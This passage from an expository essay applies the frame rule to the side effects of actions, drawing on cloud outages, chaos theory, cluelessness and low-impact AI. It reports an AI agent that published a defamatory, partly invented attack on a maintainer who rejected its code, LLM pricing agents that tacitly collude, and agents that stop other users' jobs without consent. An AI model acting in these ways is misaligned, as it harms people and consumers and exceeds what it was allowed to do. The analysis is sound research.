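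EC2 launches took another three hours to resume after DynamoDB recovered, because so many leases had expired. "New launches need DynamoDB" leaves out this delay. Galmiche and colleagues' framework can represent it if the behaviour of the record is its whole history, including how long it was empty. A useful guarantee might then be that launches recover by themselves after any interruption shorter than, say, ten minutes. To find the right limit, someone would have to test recovery with a realistic number of expired leases. After the outage, AWS began building more tests of the lease program's recovery.

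### Checking one run at a time

Nobody is likely to write a complete set of behaviours for a cloud with hundreds of services. In *Interfaces in Ecosystems*, Bujorianu, Caulfield and colleagues use a less demanding method, which they illustrate with a computer model of a supply chain.

In the model, three suppliers send parts to a manufacturer, and a truck takes the finished goods to a distributor. Each part of the model has an interface, which consists of the locations and actions through which it interacts with the others. Each also has formulae that must remain true when the parts are joined. The manufacturer requires fewer than 5 per cent of a supplier's goods to be faulty. The truck has a maximum load, and the distributor accepts only batches above a minimum size. If the truck holds 80 items and the distributor requires 100, the check at the distributor will fail when the first truckload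 arrives.

The program checks a formula whenever a relevant location or process changes. It does not examine how a supplier makes its goods, so the modeller can replace a supplier that goes out of business and apply the same check. Bujorianu and colleagues call this a form of local reasoning.

A successful check is much weaker than a theorem. It shows only that the formulae held at the times checked in one run, whereas Galmiche and colleagues' principles cover every behaviour of the systems in the model. If the model includes chance, one has to run it repeatedly to gain confidence. For example, 300 independent runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if a race between two programs occurs in one run out of 100,000, then 1,000 runs have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

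Such checks are still useful if the real system acts on them. The first Enactor checked the age of its plan only at the start. If AWS had repeated the check as part of each write, the old plan could not have replaced the newer one. A second check that no change would leave the record empty would have blocked the deletion. Neither check would have required a proof about the rest of AWS. But someone has to think of the right condition beforehand, and a check on the DNS record would not have revealed Redshift's dependence on Northern Virginia.

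### Building services that fail separately

Engineers can try to remove some dependencies or limit what passes through them, instead of tracing every one. They often divide a service into cells, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. AWS Regions work like very large cells. During the October outage, customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other Regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. A single call between Regions can undo this separation, as happened with Redshift. Running the three Enactors in separate groups of data centres did not help either, because they shared a record.

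A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28 per cent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes, and the company then adopted a similar approach. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company had released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. The company planned to release both in stages, and to review every important interface on the assumption that the service on the other side would fail.

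Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that this work was complete. Its Workers service, which runs customers' programs, now has separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive each change first. If the faulty bot-detection file appeared again, Cloudflare expects that the system would detect the problem while it affected only a small percentage of traffic, and that the software would keep using the previous file. The company has not published a measured comparison to support this prediction. An operator could stage an agent's configuration changes in the same way, so that a mistake would reach only one group of customers before someone noticed it.

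Cells offer little protection from a command that applies to all of them. In February 2026, before that work was finished, Cloudflare ran a cleanup job that was supposed to withdraw unused blocks of internet addresses. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job treated an empty value as an instruction to withdraw every block. It withdrew about 1,100, roughly a quarter of the service's total, before engineers reversed the change. Like the command that zeroes every cell, the job acted on whatever blocks existed. A quota on how many blocks one job may withdraw would have limited the damage. AWS is adding such a limit to its load balancers to cap how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

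Quotas on incoming work can also keep one server's failure from overloading the others. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and together they receive 850. If one fails, the other nine each receive about 94. If a second fails, the remaining eight each receive about 106, which is more than they can handle, and all of them may fail. With a quota of 100 per server, the eight would serve 800 requests a second and refuse 50. Setting this quota is like giving each program permission to use a fixed amount of memory.

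Microsoft had a failure of this kind on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) reports that a hidden defect made the servers that handle connections to its email service unresponsive under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The system automatically moved traffic from each failed server to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. This failover was meant to protect customers from the loss of one server, but it made the servers depend on each other. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe.

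A caller can also make an overload worse by repeating failed requests. *RetryGuard* (2025) measured this with a Lambda function that wrote to DynamoDB under AWS's default retry settings. Lambda can add capacity almost instantly, but DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and its costs rose by about 20 per cent because it added more capacity than it needed. Software called a circuit breaker limits such retries by stopping calls to a service after repeated errors and trying again later. The designer must provide a fallback for the caller to use while calls are stopped.

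Cloudflare's engineers in effect did this by hand when they made Workers KV bypass the failing software. The AWS Support Center had an automatic version, designed to bypass an account-data system if it did not respond successfully. A circuit breaker has to detect a fault before it can act, and it may not detect one when a system returns invalid answers instead of errors. This happened during the October outage, so the bypass did not work and legitimate customers could not open support cases.

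Physical separation also has limits. AWS divides each Region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that one local failure should not affect them all. In 2026, drone strikes during the war with Iran damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS could not restore data stored only in one particular UAE zone. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones, and AWS could not restore data stored only in that Region, even if customers had spread it over more than one zone.

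## Messages, prices and shared resources: actions among people

After the AWS outage, engineers could trace each failure to a program that had reacted to a missing record or a failed check. When an agent's action affects people, some of the consequences depend on what they decide, which no configuration file lists in advance. Other effects happen without anyone making a decision.

### A web page about a maintainer

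Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that was supposed to make part of the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, rejected it because the project accepts new code only if a person takes part and can show that they understand it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him online and attacked him in a post on its own blog. The agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but left the post online.

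The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days later. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* had argued that someone had probably directed the agent to produce hyperbolic posts.

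On all these accounts, the agent added one new page to its own site and altered no existing file. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer could honestly mark a tool that only creates pages as non-destructive, because it makes only additions. The operator had also put the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, since the agent could still publish.

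The page had its effects through the people who read it and what they did next. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) documents further effects. The news site Ars Technica covered the episode on 13 February and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. The reporter, who was ill with a fever, had pasted Shambaugh's account into ChatGPT and mistaken its paraphrases for his words. Ars Technica withdrew the story two days later and later fired the reporter.

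The attack did not get the code into Matplotlib. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The owner of a code repository can find many of a push's effects by reading the automation settings, but there is no similar place to look up the effects of publishing a public page. People may read the page years later, and Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI system will find it while reviewing his job application. Publishing the same text on a private copy of the blog would have shown only that a page appeared, and deleting the real page would not restore the reporter's job.

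### Two firms, two prices

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. The number of units each shop sells is 12, minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price. If both charge 4, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium and use it as the competitive level. A single owner of both shops would charge 6.

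| Price at shop A | Price at shop B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 27 | 40.5 |

Between the first row and the second, A changes its own price and B does nothing, yet B earns 8 more because it gains customers. Between the third row and the fourth, B undercuts A, and A loses 9. If A retaliated, prices could fall back to 4, and each shop would earn 32. A shop that expects retaliation may therefore keep its price at 6 without any agreement, and its customers then pay 50% more than the competitive price.

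Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would end up in such a position. In a simulated market, a separate agent set each firm's prices. After every round, each agent saw all the prices and how much it had sold itself. The researchers asked it in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. They did not tell it how demand worked, that its rival was a computer, or that it should avoid price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

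When two such agents faced each other, prices quickly rose well above the competitive level. How far they rose depended on a few lines of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. With the first, profits came close to the most that a single owner of both firms could have earned, which in the example above would mean prices near 6 rather than 4.

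Fish and colleagues also showed that the agents' reasoning about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. After a rival cut its price, agents charged less for several rounds, and this response faded over time, which is consistent with retaliation. The main results held when the firms used different pricing agents, and with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

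If the state records only posted prices, each firm's price is like a separate memory cell, and changing one doesn't change the other. But a firm's profit has no separate cell, because it depends on both prices. So when firm A changes its price, firm B's price can stay in the frame while B's profit changes, just as "the bomb is on the wagon" stayed true while the bomb moved. The agent that chooses a price also reads its rival's, so a proof about how it behaves without a rival would not carry over to a market with one.

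Similar effects appear in other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to supply. Firms with a lasting memory divided the products between them without communicating directly. The paper also cites work in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the expense of the consumers those agents served. All these results come from experiments or models, so they cannot show whether the generative AI pricing tools adopted by several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have raised fares.

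### One budget, many agents

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when people's agents draw on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone. They chose requests that a current model could handle on its own, so that any difference would come from coordination.

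In the first setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI providers meter use. In the second, developers' agents shared the machines that test code before a release deadline. In the third, patients' agents shared a clinic's calendar, and in the fourth, personal assistants shared a food order or a travel booking. These are the average results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could message each other:

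| Shared resource | Measure of success | Team: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Single agent: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Testing machines | Value of released fixes, as a share of the best possible plan | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

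With food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

The token budget resembles the machine with room for only three memory cells. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million. Any job an agent starts can leave another user's job without tokens, even if the agent never touches that user's files. Opus 5's agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, but their teams achieved less than a third of the possible value. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models interfered with other users' jobs in this way roughly four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference, although the users whose jobs were stopped may have objected.

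Giving each user 25 million tokens would separate the agents' token use, just as separation logic can divide permission to use memory. No agent could then use up another's share. But a user with urgent work could not draw on tokens that a colleague was using for something trivial, and someone has to compare all the users' jobs to find the most valuable plan. Paliskara and colleagues got better results by adding a leader, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent.

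Timing was part of the problem in the personal assistant setting. One user might ask to order only a side dish, and the request was almost always sent to the agent responsible for the order. But it reached that agent's context before the agent placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The first Enactor at AWS similarly acted on out-of-date information. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without the block fixed 46 per cent.

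In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did better when the agents could not message each other. They succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent when the agents could send messages. Without messages, the agents could still share information through patients' notes. Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients the same day helped much more, raising the success rate of teams with messaging to 95.3 per cent.

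Testing agents one at a time can completely miss problems that arise in groups. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents, each of which chose where to send a request. A group could complete up to eight jobs if its members spread their requests well. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Across all groups, the two arrangements used the same set of prompts, so only the grouping differed. With the model Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to one resource when the numbers were the same, and 158 did when they were different. Yet groups with a common number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers.

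### No interference

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they run experiments on people. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) traces their usual assumption to the statistician David Cox, who stated it in 1958. "No interference" means that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people receive. If wᵢ is person i's treatment and Yᵢ the outcome, then

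> Yᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = Yᵢ(wᵢ).

This resembles the frame rule, with one person's treatment as the command and everyone else's outcomes as the frame. However, those outcomes may change over time, as long as they are what they would have been without that person's treatment. Ciliberto and colleagues' condition on payment records uses a similar comparison.

Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments and 200 patients who want one. Experimenters give half the patients, chosen at random, an AI agent that books instantly. All 100 of them get an appointment, and nobody else does. If every patient had an agent, half would get an appointment, the same as if nobody had an agent. So the apparent rise in a patient's chance from 0 to 100 per cent measures how well the agent takes appointments from other patients.

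To detect such interference, researchers can run two experiments at once. *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Divide the people into clusters, for example by clinic.
2. Choose half the clusters at random. In half of these, treat everyone, and in the others, treat nobody.
3. In the remaining clusters, ignore the clusters and treat a random half of the people.
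4. Estimate the effect of the treatment separately from steps 2 and 3, and compare the estimates.

*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) explains that without interference, it should make no difference whether people are treated individually or as part of a cluster. In the clinic example, the estimate is zero from whole clinics and 100 percentage points from individual patients, so there is interference. In a real experiment, chance also produces a gap between the two estimates, so researchers divide the gap by an estimate of its typical random variation. At the usual 5 per cent level, they reject "no interference" if this ratio is at least 1.96 in a large sample, or at least about 4.5 for a more cautious test.

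The design in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) requires no model of who affects whom, but it can miss interference if the clusters are badly chosen. If the experimenters grouped patients from a single clinic at random, patients would compete with members of other groups as much as with members of their own, and the two estimates would agree although both were wrong. Another kind of test holds the treatment of a chosen set of people fixed and checks whether their outcomes vary with the treatment of others.

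The usual fix is to assign treatments to whole clusters. According to *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024), researchers often give every student in a school the same treatment, for convenience or because they expect students to affect each other. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes the same approach for online auctions, where researchers group auctions by keyword, and for social networks, where a company may release a new feature in some countries but not others. This works only if there are few connections between clusters.

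Assigning treatment by cluster also makes the results less precise. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) notes that researchers generally expect cluster designs to reduce bias but increase variance. A trial with 40 clinics of 200 patients each has 8,000 patients but only 40 clinics to assign. A compromise is to treat different proportions of people in different clusters, which can also show how the effect on each person changes as more people receive the treatment.

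Clustering enlarges the unit until most of the effects fall inside it, much as adding the free set to an allocator's state makes allocation local. For the token budget, the natural cluster is everyone who shares it. The comparison between teams and single agents already uses this cluster, because each run served the whole group in one way. For pricing agents, the cluster is the whole market. The attack on Shambaugh has no obvious cluster, because anyone could read the page and pass it on.

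### Signing a contract

An action can also change many people's legal position without those people reacting to it or knowing about it. Suppose a company authorises an agent to sell a building with 40 flats, and the agent signs the contract that completes the sale. In many countries the leases continue with the buyer as landlord, so 40 tenants now owe rent to someone else.

The sale is like driving a loaded truck, because its description includes the building and its new owner but not the tenants. The effects follow from a rule that applies to whoever holds a lease at the time, so anyone with the rule and the list of leases can work them out before the agent signs. As with the parcels, one could instead record only that rent goes to the building's owner. The sale would then change only one fact.

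The law limits the footprints of such acts. As a general rule, a contract imposes duties only on the people who make it, and sellers cannot transfer ownership they do not have. These rules let people ignore most contracts they haven't signed. There are exceptions, including the case of the tenants, but lawyers can usually find out what they are.

The effect of a signature can still depend on documents that the agent has not seen. Suppose a café's agent orders coffee from one supplier. The order is fine if the café has no other contracts, but if the café has promised to buy only from a different supplier, the order breaks that promise. This is close to a failure of safety monotonicity, except that the order goes through without an error, and the café may learn of the problem only when the other supplier complains.

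### Other people's choices

One might reply that people cause their own reactions. The agent published a page, but the reporter used ChatGPT without checking the quotations, and his employer dismissed him. The reporter accepted the blame. On this view, the agent's footprint was one web page, and the rest was other people's doing.

This reply barely applies to the token budget. Once an agent has used up the tokens, a colleague's job cannot run, whatever the colleague decides. A tenant's landlord changes whether or not the tenant does anything. Customers can refuse to pay a higher price, but then they must go without or buy elsewhere, so they are affected either way. The reply is strongest for messages, because their effects depend on readers who could have checked, ignored or disbelieved them.

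Even there, it does not make the footprint smaller in the sense that the frame rule needs. We can treat each reader's reaction as a separate command, as we could treat the deployment after a push, so that the agent's own command changes only the page. But to conclude that the reporter's job is safe while both commands run, we would need the concurrency rule, which requires the commands to be separate. They are not, because the reporter's actions depended on a story that the page had started. The frame rule also makes no exception for changes that someone else freely chose to make.

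The reply does matter for responsibility. Courts often treat another person's free and deliberate act as a reason not to hold the first person liable for what followed. Several people can also be responsible for different things. The reporter was responsible for the false quotations, and the operator for running an agent that could publish attacks on people without review. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, similarly says that "'The model did it' is not compliance" for companies that delegate their pricing.

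Other people's choices also make the effects uncertain. Publishing the page made the job loss possible but not certain, since another reporter might have checked the quotations, and nobody could have put that outcome in a specification beforehand. Readers' hostility was much easier to foresee, because the agent wrote the page to turn them against Shambaugh and shame him into accepting its code. The operator could have required the agent to hold every post about a named person until someone had read it. That person could then have stopped the page before it had any effects.

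## The argument that every act affects everything

After an AI agent published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, the effects spread through readers until a reporter lost his job. One could argue that the effects of every act eventually spread like this, so every act's footprint is the whole world. The frame rule would then hold only for idealised computer memory. Versions of this argument come from physics, logic, ethics and AI safety, and some are stronger objections to the rule than others.

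### Small disturbances

Objects attract each other by gravity however far apart they are. If someone moves a 1 kg book by a metre, the acceleration its gravity causes 1,000 km away changes by up to about 10⁻²⁸ metres per second squared. No instrument could detect this change, but the frame property requires the added part of the state to stay exactly the same. If the state includes the exact motion of all matter, moving the book violates the frame property.

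Small differences can also grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this when he typed numbers from a printout back into a weather simulation. The printout had shortened the numbers, for instance from .506127 to .506. The new forecast differed dramatically from the old one, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that two slightly different states can evolve into considerably different ones even when the equations contain no randomness.

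Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, estimated that small errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, while errors in finer details, such as the positions of clouds, double in hours or less. If the book's extra pull acts for one second, it changes an object's speed by about 10⁻²⁸ metres per second. After 93 doublings, the difference is about 1 metre per second. Even at three days per doubling, this takes about nine months, assuming that such tiny differences grow at the same rate as larger ones.

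In the subtitle of his 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He left the question open, though people often quote it as if the answer were yes. He thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was overwhelming, but a butterfly disturbs only a small volume of air. He suggested that the disturbance might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and might never cross the equator.

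He also proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances change the order of tornadoes and other events but not how often they occur. If so, when a butterfly flaps its wings, the frequency of tornadoes could be in the frame, but the date of the next tornado could not.

### The limit of weather prediction

In Lorenz's 1963 model, a small enough disturbance makes no noticeable difference for as long as one likes. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the atmosphere seems to be worse, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes and gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the boxes removes some errors, but those that remain are smaller in scale and grow twice as fast, so the improvement is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However often one repeats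 this, the total never exceeds

> 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 14 days.

On this account, making a disturbance smaller can delay its effect on the weather only up to a limit. Lorenz's 1969 calculations put that limit at about an hour for predicting individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether such a limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He related the question to the problem of whether smooth flows always stay smooth. A proof that some flows stop being smooth would not by itself show that ordinary weather becomes unpredictable after a fixed time.

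Estimates of the limit have risen somewhat. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, list several and add a much longer one of their own:

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forecasts outside the tropics, if errors in the starting conditions were a tenth of today's | About 15 days |
| Detailed simulations, outside the tropics | 17 days |
| Detailed simulations, in the tropics | Over 20 days |
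| Averages of many forecasts | About 23 days |
| An AI model with starting conditions tuned to match the known outcome | 27.5 days for useful skill, 33 days for any detectable skill |

For the last row, they took an AI weather model called GraphCast and adjusted its starting conditions to bring its forecasts closer to the actual weather in 2020. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. Forecasters can't do this in advance because it requires knowing the outcome, but they argue that it would work only if the atmosphere were predictable for that long. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

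Their evidence is not conclusive. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so some of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

AI models also tend to understate how fast small disturbances grow. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts from only one starting date, and found that recent models designed to represent uncertainty still struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that are coarse-grained, meaning that they leave out small and fast processes.

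They demonstrated this with a simple system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Neural networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small disturbances. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, but they forecast the slow variables with errors about seven times smaller. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With a 24-hour time step, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With a one-hour step, disturbances grew much faster and the forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

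So a model can predict coarse variables well by accounting for the average effect of the small ones, without tracking each one. But disturbances then grow more slowly in the model than in reality, which weakens the case for a 33-day limit. GraphCast also lacks the rapid early growth.

### Signals take time

No influence travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. An act that takes a thousandth of a second therefore cannot affect, or be affected by, anything more than 300 km away before it ends. These two limits are close counterparts of the two conditions for a local action. The distant state may still change by itself, so "left alone" here means that it is the same as it would have been without the act.

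However, light could travel halfway round the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, so a tool call that takes one second could affect any place on Earth before it ends. The speed limit therefore gives an exact frame rule, but it is of little use for anything an agent does on Earth.

Einstein gave a more general reason to believe in locality. In 1948 he formulated a principle of local action for two objects A and B that are far apart: "external influence on A has no direct influence on B". *Principle of locality* reports that he held that without this principle there could be no nearly closed systems, and therefore no laws that experiments could check. If the time a ball took to fall in a laboratory depended on what was happening in every other city, for example, nobody could repeat the experiment.

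The success of experiments is good evidence that most distant influences are absent or too weak to matter, but it does not show that they are exactly zero. The principle of locality rules out only direct influence, so one thing can still affect a distant one through whatever lies between them.

Quantum mechanics complicates this. *Einstein on EPR* cites the historian Don Howard's distinction between locality and separability, the condition that the states of two distant systems together determine their joint state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science* explains that Einstein regarded separability as virtually a precondition for physics. Entangled particles appear to violate it. Measurements of two such particles may always give opposite results, even though each particle is equally likely to give either result. Describing each particle separately would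 leave out this connection, just as describing two random variables separately leaves out any dependence between them.

Entanglement still can't carry a signal. Nothing an experimenter does to one particle changes the probability of any measurement result for the other, considered alone. Those probabilities can therefore be part of the frame even when the state of the pair can't be split into a separate state for each particle.

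### Fridgeons

In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on physics. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a single act changes a fact about each of them.

Fodor used fridgeons, which he did not think mattered, to argue that "assume that most things stay the same" is useful advice only after we have decided which properties count. If we count being a fridgeon, flipping the switch changes every particle. He doubted that anyone could give a general rule for excluding such properties.

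Separation logic does not need to exclude them. Let the cell at address f contain 1 if the fridge is on and 0 if it is off, and let the cell at address p represent a particle. Then switching the fridge off satisfies

> {f ↦ 1} switch {f ↦ 0}.

The assertion that the particle is a fridgeon is p ↦ − * f ↦ 1. If we tried to use it as the frame, the precondition would require two separate cells at address f, which is impossible. The derived triple is true but never applies, so it cannot lead to a false conclusion. With just p ↦ − as the frame, we get

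> {f ↦ 1 * p ↦ −} switch {f ↦ 0 * p ↦ −}.

From this we can work out that the particle still exists and is no longer a fridgeon.

The drawback of this solution is that many facts people care about resemble fridgeons. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for £10 plus 20 per cent tax. If the government raises the tax to 25 per cent, the customer pays £12.50 instead of £12, although nobody has edited the lamp's record. We can infer from the frame rule that the price before tax is still £10, but to find out what the customer pays, we have to combine that with the new tax rate, and do the same for every other product. It is even harder to work out whether the shop is still the cheapest in town, because that depends on every shop's prices.

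We also cannot use the separating conjunction to state that two particles are fridgeons, because both statements need the cell at f. We could give each particle a share of that cell, but the switch would then need every share to write to the cell, so its footprint would extend to every particle's state.

So the switch is local in one description but not the other, like the integer operations that Raza and Gardner examined. The logic lets us work out what follows from a division of the state. But outside computer memory someone has to choose the division, and Fodor's challenge applies to that choice.

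### Who is later born

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that even trivial acts have enormous consequences, because they affect who is later born. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions and the stranger conceives a child that evening, the minute's delay may change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will affect other people's timing, and after enough generations the whole population may consist of different people, some of whom may be tyrants or great doctors. Lenman concluded that we have no idea whether the overall consequences of an act are good or bad, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

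An act's good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, even in the long run. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* compares them to a random walk, which almost certainly ends somewhere other than where it began. Suppose an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The chance that they cancel exactly is less than one in a thousand, and the total is typically about 1,000 away from zero.

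An act's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves (2016) claims in *Cluelessness* that an unforeseeable effect adds zero to this value if we have no reason to think the effect is more likely to be good than bad. In an example from *The Cluelessness Objection*, saving a child's life still has an expected value of one life saved, however little we know about the distant future.

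Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities are treated as equally likely by default. Such principles are controversial because the probabilities can depend on how one lists the possibilities. Greaves replied that a restricted version is clearly reasonable in these simple cases, since you have no more reason to think that asking for directions will lead to a tyrant than that not asking will.

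The reply does not cover what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect effects in both directions but cannot weigh them against each other. Suppose a charity gives fishermen cheap loans for better boats. Their families will earn more, but the fishermen may catch so many fish that the next generation has none. These effects do not come from chance timing, so we cannot assume they are equally likely to help or harm.

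Philosophers still disagree about how far this problem extends. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that we can prefer one act to another on impartial grounds only if we can show that the preferred act has higher expected value in some broad sense, and that a good rule of thumb is not enough. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that it is far too early to conclude that we are clueless, since further inquiry might still help.

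Greaves's cancellation is also weaker than a frame rule because it describes what we should expect given our evidence. New evidence can overturn it, much like the common sense law of inertia. Lorenz's proposal about tornadoes is a claim about the atmosphere itself, and it could be false regardless of what anyone knows. An act could therefore change the world's statistics without changing our expectations.

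### Low-impact AI

AI safety researchers met the same problem when they tried to design AI systems that avoid large side effects. For example, a very capable AI asked to paint every car pink could use tiny self-replicating machines that keep spreading after the cars are finished. Nobody can list every such disaster in advance, so the researchers hoped to penalise side effects in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Low impact* explains why the obvious penalty, a count of the variables an act affects, fails. Every act, even the switching of a transistor inside the AI, has some minute influence on everything that light from it can later reach. All acts therefore receive the same maximum penalty, so the penalty has no effect on what the AI chooses. The penalty might seem to work during training, while the AI has a crude model of the world in which acts affect few things, and then fail once the AI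 learns more physics.

Measuring the size of each change does not solve this. If any act eventually rearranges the weather completely, the AI gains nothing by refraining from causing a hurricane on purpose.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose comparing probabilities instead. Let X mean that someone turns the AI on, and ¬X that the AI stays off. The AI tries to maximise

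> U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. To define R, they describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values for these variables, then

> R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|.

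Suppose the only variable is whether a hurricane hits a certain city this year, and the chance is 10 per cent with the AI off. If the AI's ordinary activity stirs the air unpredictably, the chance stays at 10 per cent and R is 0, even if the AI does cause a hurricane. If the AI steers a hurricane towards the city and raises the chance to 90 per cent, R is 0.8. Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar example of an AI that tips a very close election by making breakfast for an unpredictable voter. The effect is large, but they do not count it as high impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same.

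The formula has a weakness when there are many variables. Suppose one variable records whether people are still in control, and 30 others are like fair coin flips. People are certain to be in control with the AI off and certain not to be with it on. Each complete set of values then has a probability of at most about one in a billion, so R is also about one in a billion, despite the catastrophe. Comparing the probabilities for each variable separately would reveal the loss of control. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one possibility and mention that softer versions could work.

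A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* objects that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use vast power to cancel its own butterfly effects and return the world to its original path. This is a serious problem if the penalty compares actual outcomes, but less serious if it compares probabilities, because preventing every hurricane would reduce the chance of one from 10 per cent to 0 and raise the penalty R to 0.1.

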